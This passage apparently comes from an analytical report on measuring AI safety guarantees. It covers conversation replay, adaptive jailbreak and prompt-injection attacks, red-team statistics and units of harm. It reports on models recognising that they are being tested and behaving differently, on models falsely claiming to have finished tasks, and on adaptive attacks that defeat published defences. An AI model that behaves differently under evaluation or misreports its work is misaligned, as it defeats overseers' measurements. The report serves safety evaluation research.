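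GPT-5.4's failure rates on challenging prompts were mostly upper bounds on its failure rates in production. In the seven categories where the model failed on any challenging prompts, it failed far less often in production. But the bound is loose, since even a perfect score on a few hundred hard prompts cannot support a guarantee of at most 1 failure in 10,000. It also depends on the testers knowing which inputs are hard, and OpenAI's synthetic cybersecurity prompts were easier than real ones.

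Developers often want to draw the stronger conclusion that a model with better scores on hard tests will also be safer in ordinary use. The 54% result counts against this, but with only 13 cases it is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 25% to 81%, even if the cases were independent. Without the three ties on extremism prompts, the hard-test score moved the right way in 7 of 10 cases. Hard-test scores may therefore help predict safety in ordinary use, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them to do so.

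The likely weak point is the single scale of difficulty. The challenging prompts come from earlier models' failures, so they are hard for those models, but a new model can fail in other ways. GPT-5 did not exhibit calculator hacking, so no collection of its failures could have included it.

Williams and colleagues also converted scores on the challenging prompts into forecasts. For each category, they fitted a line relating the score to the production rate for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. These predictions were more accurate than the replay's for harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. They were less accurate in the other six categories, and badly wrong for non-violent wrongdoing (0.7 per 100,000 forecast, 11.4 observed). Three models are very few for fitting a line, so data from more models might improve the method.

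Hard tests are still necessary. OpenAI says the replay cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and some of the most serious failures may be rarer than that.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Exchangeability requires that nothing about an input reveals whether it came from the test or from deployment. Testers usually think of this in terms of subject matter, but a model may detect cues they overlooked. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model also behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the measured harm rate is wrong even when the test covers all the right subjects.

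Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of test conversations correctly, testers will measure a harm rate of 0.01%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its harm rate in use will be 0.95%, or 95 times as high.

Williams and colleagues measured how readily GPT-5.2 identified different inputs as tests. They gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. Separate monitors searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an evaluation and for any mention of how someone might grade or oversee it.

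| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding benchmark) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Every group of traditional tests scored between 98.9% and 100% in the first column. The copy of the model seemed to rely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

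The first column overstates the practical problem because the copy was asked directly whether it was in a test, and a model at work may not reason about that at all. The other two columns are closer to what matters, and in those too the replay looked like real use. But similar percentages don't prove that the two sets are exchangeable. A model could classify 5% of each as tests and still distinguish them side by side, so the paired comparison for coding tasks is a stricter check.

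Newer models may make the problem worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, reports that models' awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late stages of one training run. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that such awareness had already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

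Models can also suspect they are being tested in replayed conversations. When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so part of the difference may come from Astra rather than the simulation. But the simulated version also fooled the judge less often than before, in 42.6% of pairs. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol on the full set of tasks, and 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness could still matter.

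### Who is missing from the sample

The ChatGPT forecasts describe only the conversations that OpenAI was able and permitted to replay. Williams and colleagues left out:

- customers of ChatGPT Enterprise
- developers and businesses that reach the models through the API, OpenAI's programming interface
- users of Codex, the coding agent (studied separately, using employees' tasks)
- temporary chats, a ChatGPT option
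- conversations with file attachments
- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- OpenAI's own employees

They also studied only the Thinking versions of the models, which reason at length before answering. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings to capture "the vast majority of usage". That suggests the Thinking models handle a minority of conversations.

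Some of these gaps could easily affect the harm rate. People may choose a temporary chat, or refuse to share data, because the subject is sensitive. A business that uses the API writes its own standing instructions, which can change how the model behaves. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't reveal such differences, because OpenAI applied the same exclusions to both sets of conversations. The median error of 1.5 therefore applies only to the filtered traffic.

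Missing traffic matters more when it makes up a larger share of use. Suppose the sample represents 70% of all use and has a harm rate of 5 per 100,000. The overall rate stays below 10 per 100,000 only if the rate in the other 30% is below about 22 per 100,000. The developer must either measure that 30% separately or limit the guarantee to the 70% that the sample represents.

### A public substitute for private logs

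Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, the public collection of volunteers' conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they could also tell which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

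These are good results for conversations two or three years old. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes, at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations did not behave this way. A prefix only has to give the model an opportunity to fail, and people were already asking for calculations in 2023.

WildChat was a much worse guide to failures connected with longer tasks and tools. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six such categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, and errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The comparison was with ordinary ChatGPT use, which contains far fewer agentic tasks than Codex use does, so WildChat might be an even poorer guide to coding agents.

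WildChat's volunteers agreed in advance to publish what they wrote, which probably kept some sensitive conversations out. Since they were all talking to ChatGPT, WildChat may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other developers' models. Only the developers can check this, by comparing WildChat results with their own logs.

### What other usage logs show

The best-known public log gives a much higher figure for harmful content. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a free website that required no registration. An automated filter flagged 5% of them. It flagged a conversation if either the user's message or the model's reply triggered it, so the 5% is not a harm rate. The filter also missed many harmful conversations. Kaur used this collection to represent ordinary use, but Zheng and colleagues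 warn that its topics may not match those of the real world. Some clusters of near-identical messages probably came from automated scripts.

Their figures also show how much users can differ from one model to another, even on the same website. The filter flagged user messages in 2.8% of conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat and in 22.8% of those with Vicuna-33B. It flagged the models' replies in 0.18% and 21.6% of conversations. The second model's rate of flagged replies was therefore about 122 times the first's. That factor is the product of two others:

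- Users of Vicuna-33B sent flagged messages about 8 times as often.
- Vicuna-33B produced flagged replies about 15 times as often in conversations with such messages.

Replaying Llama's conversations on Vicuna would have captured the second factor and missed the first. Repeated prompts may inflate the figures, since Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates. But people who want a particular kind of content have an obvious reason to choose the model that provides it.

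Anthropic studies its own traffic with Clio, a tool that uses AI models to summarize conversations and group them by subject, so that staff need not read them. *Clio* (2024) applies the tool to the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. To protect privacy, the tool discards small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of its privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off. With that cut-off, a kind of failure that occurs once in 25,000 conversations would be missing from the results for a million conversations if it formed its own group, because the group would contain only about 40.

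Clio can still measure a harm that researchers define in advance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used it to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for cases in which the model might lead users to false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher for subjects such as relationships and lifestyle, so the overall figure would be a poor guide for a company that offers a relationship-advice chatbot.

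Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could reflect a change in the model, in how people use it or in who chooses to leave feedback, and the study can't separate these.

Choosing conversations by user feedback is also risky because a search for unhappy users would find too many failures of one kind and too few of another. Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports a different pattern for failures in general. ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behavior.

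Sheahan's examples also show what a one-reply replay can miss. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the model supplied code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. A replay stops before that complaint, so a grader would have to spot the ambiguity in the request without seeing the complaint.

### Drift, new features and users who adapt

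Even a complete and unbiased log covers only past conversations, and failure rates can change afterward. Williams and colleagues tracked failure rates from week to week while the same model was in service. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so users did not cause all of the variation. Still, a forecast based on an unusual month could be wrong by more than the effect of the new model. Williams and colleagues had used data from long periods to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

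New features are a harder problem because old conversations contain no examples of their use. If a model gains the ability to make purchases, no prefix from last month has a user asking it to buy something with that feature. The test therefore places no limit on the harm rate, as with the encoded requests in the earlier example. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken as evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model can do.

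Users also adapt to the model. Within a conversation, each message responds to the replies before it. If the old model refused a request, the prefix may show the user rephrasing it, whereas the new model might have complied at once and the conversation would have gone differently. Between conversations, people learn what a model is good at and bring it different work. A more capable model may attract longer and riskier tasks, and one that refuses less may attract the users seen in the Vicuna figures. Because the deployment population depends partly on the new model, nobody can sample it before release.

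A developer could allow for this by leaving a margin between the failure rate it measures and the rate it promises. The change in prefixes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused errors of up to about a factor of 2.5. To promise fewer than 10 failures per 100,000 with that margin, the developer would need a measured rate below 4 per 100,000. Allowing for the 21-fold miss would require a measured rate below about 1 in 210,000, which is roughly the lowest rate that OpenAI says the method can measure.

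Using any such margin means assuming that the next release will resemble earlier ones, so we now assume exchangeability across releases as well as conversations. The study covers three changes of model. Even if those three and the next one were exchangeable, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that the next one produced the largest error of the four.

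## Can attacks be sampled like ordinary inputs?

A developer can draw last month's conversations at random and treat them as a rough stand-in for next month's. Attacks are harder to sample because attackers choose their inputs after seeing how the system responds. They look for inputs x with a high failure probability h(x), so the distribution of attacks depends on h and shifts whenever the developer changes the defence. Once the developer fixes the weaknesses that a test exposed, attackers look for others, so the test attacks and the next real ones are not exchangeable.

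Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how large this effect can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to read. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The study assumed an attacker with large computing resources, so these rates show that a determined attacker can break the defences but don't measure how often real attackers do.

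Attackers also share and repeat attacks that work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyzed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. One contestant's 63 near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. On several models, successes became more frequent after a few thousand attempts, possibly because contestants had found an effective attack and were reusing it.

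Repetition makes a collection of attacks look more informative than it is. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times, and that training on more of these attacks left agents easier to hijack. After Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the competition data, 271,588 attempts remained, or about 585 per contestant. If outcomes for the same contestant have a correlation of 0.1, the clustering correction from the first section reduces these to the equivalent of about 4,600 independent attempts. The published 95% interval for attacks on tool-using agents is 4.68% to 4.96%, and an interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts are close to independent.

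### Whom the red-team datasets represent

AdvBench and HarmBench are lists of things a model should refuse. They reflect their compilers' view of what attackers want, not a sample of requests from real attackers. The proportions are therefore arbitrary, and doubling the number of questions about fraud would change the average failure rate even if real attacks stayed the same.

The compilers can also misjudge what is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another set of 160 "harmful" questions, which models had answered 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. One question is how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten questions about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven.

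Attacks can also come from other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated red-teamer that learned to attack through self-play. An evaluator can sample this kind of attacker properly by restarting the same program as often as needed, with no memory of earlier runs, so that the runs are independent draws from one distribution. The zero-failure formula then applies, but the resulting certificate covers only that program. It is evidence about human attackers only to the extent that they attack in similar ways.

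Attacks collected in the wild would represent real attackers more directly, but only those whose attempts somebody noticed and recorded. Public chat logs are a poor substitute. For example, the filter used on LMSYS-Chat-1M flags harmful content, which is different from an attempt to defeat a model's safety training.

The largest public efforts are competitions, many of them run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from that spring, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Direct attacks through the chat window succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and prompt injections in 27.1%. The overall rate of 12.7% depends on how often contestants chose each type of attack, and an even split would have given about 16%.

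Attacks collected in competitions represent people who attack for prizes under the organizers' rules. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, attackers could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks rather than as real-world frequencies. I would read "upper bound" narrowly. The average includes many failures by unskilled contestants, and a few skilled ones disproportionately influenced the results, so an expert with the same information could do much better than 0.5%.

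Organizers often turn a competition into a benchmark by keeping the attacks that worked, which changes the population again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had been the most vulnerable model in the competition, but the selected attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%).

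The success rate on such a benchmark also depends on which models the attacks first worked on. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A benchmark with more attacks from the first group would make Opus look almost invulnerable.

Gray Swan has responded to changing attacks by repeating its contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reports a new version with $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Regular rounds give a more current picture, but larger prizes may attract different people and more effort, so a higher attack success rate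 in the new version would not by itself show that models had become weaker.

### A worst case over all inputs

If attacks have no stable distribution, a developer could instead try to promise that h(x) stays below some limit for every possible input. An attacker could then search for better inputs but never exceed that limit. Random testing can't establish this, because a sample with no failures supports a limit on the average of h, but not on its maximum. If one prompt in a trillion always breaks the model, a million random prompts will almost certainly miss it.

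Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that for a certain class of models no such promise can hold. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad behavior) to +1 (very good) and write the model's output distribution as a mixture:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The theorem has three main assumptions:

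- α is greater than zero, however small.
- After any prompt, the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ.
- The two components stay distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence from P₋ gives on average at least β units of evidence that it came from P₋ and not P₊.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε. A sufficient length for that prompt, in sentences, is

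(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives a prompt length of between 1.2 and 7.2 sentences. Even when ln(1/α) is 18, α is only about 1 in 66 million. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer lengthens the required prompt by at most 1.4 sentences. Training can therefore make a model far safer on average while hardly changing its worst case.

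Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory be a guardrail, since a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to attack successfully. By their estimates, though, the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make most services useless.

The theorem does not apply if training removes the bad behavior completely, and it covers only the model, not a service with separate filters on prompts and replies. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two components from a real model, so they estimated α and β with specially trained stand-ins. The theorem shows that a harmful prompt exists, but not how much work an attacker would need to find it.

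Another way to avoid describing attacks is to filter prompts using a model of safe ones. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, model only the distribution of safe prompts and flag whatever looks unusual, on the theory that attacks must depart from normal language. On two sets of offensive posts, their filter caught 95% of the harmful text while wrongly flagging 2.0% and 3.5% of the safe text. The best competing filters wrongly flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. But these test sets are fixed, and an attacker who adapts would imitate the 5% that got through. A harmful request in ordinary words may also not look unusual.

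### A named attacker with a limited number of attempts

Cryptographers usually promise security against any attacker with a realistic amount of computing power. A safety guarantee can likewise specify a type of attacker and a limit on attempts or effort. For example, the guarantee could be that an attacker of type A who makes 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer.

OpenAI reports a measure of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. Automated attackers derived from internal red-teaming converse with the model and adjust to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. OpenAI plots this success rate against n and finds an improvement over earlier models. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, and they differed considerably from the ones it had, so the improvement is some evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar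 attackers. OpenAI ran the test without the live service's additional safeguards, such as classifiers, so the results apply to the model and not the whole product.

The success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the chance of success over many. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But if 2% of attackers always succeed and the rest never do, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker succeeds within 100 attempts is still 2%.

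Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own success probability θ and that repeated attempts at the same request are independent. The chance of success within n attempts is then

1 − E[(1 − θ)^n]

where the average E is over requests. They describe the spread of θ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The middle column below uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 4.9, chosen here to give an average of 2%.

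| Attempts | Independent, all at 2% | θ varies by request | Wholly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 27% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 42% | 2% |

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates for 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

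Their forecasts depend on the requests and the attacker, and the beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports two groups of requests, one that succeeds on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely does. Many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. Some of these may be impossible, but a request with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 74% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts and a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. A test with few attempts per request can't easily separate the two cases, and the difference matters a great deal when an attacker is persistent.

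This affects how to read the outside test of Astra. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions and estimated a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% is compatible with a single-attempt rate anywhere from about 0.6%, if each attempt succeeds in almost entirely different scenarios, to 8.5%, if every attempt succeeds in the same ones. The lower single-attempt rate would be more worrying for a service that allows thousands of attempts, since the cumulative success rate could keep climbing after the 15th.

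Conversely, single-attempt figures don't show how often attacks succeed over many attempts. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons would succeed in one attempt as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts on Astra were independent and attempts on Neon always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 76% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon. That combination is extreme and probably unrealistic, but the published single-attempt figures don't rule it out.

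Many published comparisons allow some attacks more attempts than others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In their own experiment on a Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 unaltered questions 50 times each, and 83% of the questions produced at least one answer that the judge counted as a success.

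Stating the maximum budget is still not quite enough. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget. The paper proposes a score that gives less weight to slower successes. A curve like OpenAI's seems more useful for a guarantee, because readers can look up the budget that matters to them without accepting someone else's weights.

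### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if it would have been more likely to succeed against an unsafe model. Kaur turns this into a measure called discrimination. Let q1 be the probability that a red-team procedure obtains a harmful output from a model with elevated risk, and q0 the probability that it does so from a model with acceptable risk. If the procedure fails, the evidence for acceptable risk, in bits, is

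|log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur gives illustrative values, which are not measurements of real procedures:

| Procedure | q1 | q0 | Trials, all without a harmful output | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 prompts | 0.38 bits |
| Campaign that separates the models well | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 campaign | 3.17 bits |
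| Campaign that separates them poorly | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 campaigns | 2.92 bits |
| Campaign that cannot separate them | 0.90 | 0.90 | any number | 0 bits |

If the good campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. All three campaigns succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a red team's failure informative.

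Both q1 and q0 are hard to estimate. Estimating q1 requires a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable, and there is none if the strongest attackers can break every existing model.

Kaur also insists that a campaign counts as one trial. Suppose an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each one in light of the last reply, and never gets a harmful answer. These messages are neither independent nor drawn from one distribution. Treating them as 100 independent trials would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate per message, at 95% confidence. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds, which is almost no guarantee.

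The single campaign may still provide 3.17 bits of evidence, because that figure compares two specific hypotheses (a 90% and a 10% chance of success), while the bound has to allow for every rate in between. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10 campaigns would succeed, the developer needs 29 failed campaigns, and for fewer than 1 in 100 it needs 299. Each must start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Expert red-teaming at that scale is expensive, so there is good reason to use automated attackers, provided that the developer names them in the guarantee.

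### A fixed set of known attacks

Instead of predicting new attacks, developers can also check that old ones no longer work. Software engineers call this regression testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming.

A fixed set of attacks removes much of the statistical difficulty, because the developer can run every attack in it, several times if the model's answers vary, without any assumption about sampling. This shows whether these particular attacks now fail, so it can catch the return of a known weakness. The results of Nasr and colleagues show that passing such a test is little evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts.

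Even as a measure of progress, a fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once developers train on it or on attacks from the same source. In its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. If a model did well on the familiar half and badly on the other, its defences would probably be specific to the attacks it had seen. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Fixed sets also become too easy, and OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass nearly everything in them. New attacks need a separate score, because if developers added them to the old set, a lower score could mean either a weaker model or a harder test.

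### Measuring risk or finding failures

Even with a named attacker and a stated budget, an attack success rate depends on how well the judge applies the intended definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues give the measured rate as

measured rate = (true positive rate) × a + (false positive rate) × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate. In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, though, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%, and one system looks safer than the other.

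False positives matter more when successful attacks are rare. If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the measured rate is 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the reported successes are false positives. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and compares eight ways of judging the same model outputs. The choice of judge and cut-off changed the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models appeared more robust.

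Red-teamers can reply that they are doing debug testing and never meant to measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt "existence proof" work, which aims to find examples of bad behavior and unanticipated problems. One reproducible failure is enough to refute a promise about all inputs. Kaur similarly argues that a harmful output testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce it, whereas any number of clean results is weak evidence that it can't.

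Researchers would need records of real attacks to connect any of these tests to the attacks a service receives. Kaur considers building a large public collection of such records a higher priority than enlarging existing benchmarks. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of the competition attacks, though they gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. Withholding the rest is reasonable because a public library of working attacks would also help attackers.

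A collection of real-world attacks would still describe only past attackers, and it would go out of date as they adapted. But it could show how many attempts people make before they give up, how often they reuse someone else's attack and how much success varies between attackers. Those facts would let a developer assume a realistic number of attempts and estimate the dependence between them, both of which are now largely guesses. Developers could publish such summaries from their own logs without releasing the attacks.

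## Should the guarantee count messages, conversations, users or whole deployments?

A guarantee that harm occurs in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases" means little unless it defines a case. A case could be a message, a conversation, one person's use of the system over a week, or a model's whole deployment. The trial unit is whatever counts as one case, and the same behavior gives a different harm rate for each unit.

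OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of distress appear in ChatGPT traffic, using two units:

| Sign of distress | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
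| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures show how often risky contexts arise, not how often the model fails in them.

The two suicide figures differ in definition as well as unit. The message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the user figure leaves out. The share of users could only be higher under the wider definition, so the threefold gap probably understates the effect of counting users instead of messages. The other two rows each use the same definition for users and messages, and their user shares are seven and five times the message shares, respectively.

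Those gaps would be even larger if the messages were spread evenly over users. Suppose everyone sends 35 messages a week. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, independently of one another, about 0.35% of users would send at least one in a week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07% of users, which would mean about five such messages per affected user.

### The period and the weight of each user

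A rate per user also depends on the period it covers, and a weekly rate doesn't determine the yearly one. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If each week's 0.15% were a new random draw, about 7.5% of regular users would show such signs at some point in a year.

A per-message guarantee doesn't distinguish between harm spread across many users and harm concentrated on a few. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1 message in 10,000, and each user sends 1,000 messages a year. If failures are independent, 9.5% of users receive at least one harmful reply that year. If failures are instead concentrated on a few users who receive 100 harmful replies each, only 0.1% of users receive any. The per-message rate is the same in both cases, though the second might be much worse for the people affected.

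A random sample of messages comes mostly from heavy users. Suppose 90% of users send 10 messages a week and get a harmful reply to 1 in 100,000, while the other 10% send 200 a week and get a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000. A randomly chosen message then has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of getting a harmful reply. If the evaluator instead picks a random user and then a random message from that user, the chance is about 1 in 9,200. A promise of "fewer than 1 in 5,000" therefore holds only if the evaluator picks users first.

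Some harms exist only in units larger than a single message. OpenAI's category of emotional reliance includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Every reply in a month of conversations might be acceptable on its own, so a test of single messages could miss the problem.

Grading errors also add up over larger units. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 0.035% of users who send 35 messages a week, which is half the published figure for psychosis or mania. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more real cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly.

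### Clustered trials

Messages from one user tend to resemble each other, so the clustering correction from the first section applies to them too. It divides the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per user and ρ is the correlation between them. The effective sample size from one user therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, ten thousand messages from one user count as at most ten independent ones.

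Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averages 0.896 across 30 models, which gives a design effect of about 40. The benchmark is therefore only as informative as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

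Asking one model the same thing repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Having a judge model grade each reply ten times therefore gives an evaluator little protection against the judge's mistakes.

The correction becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual methods then understate the uncertainty, and many benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources. The same problem could affect a business service with five large customers, even if they send millions of messages.

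Kaur gives an example of a published safety result with an unclear unit. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports a test on 328 prompts. In four cases, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Anthropic did not publish the exact number, but it noted that about half of the responses were bad in one of the four cases, which suggests that bad responses cluster on particular prompts.

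Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment because responses are what users receive. In nine safety disclosures from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm measure reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

### At least one failure in a whole deployment

For the most serious harms, even one occurrence may be unacceptable, which makes the whole deployment the natural unit. As with repeated attacks, the chance of at least one harm in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the harm rate per query.

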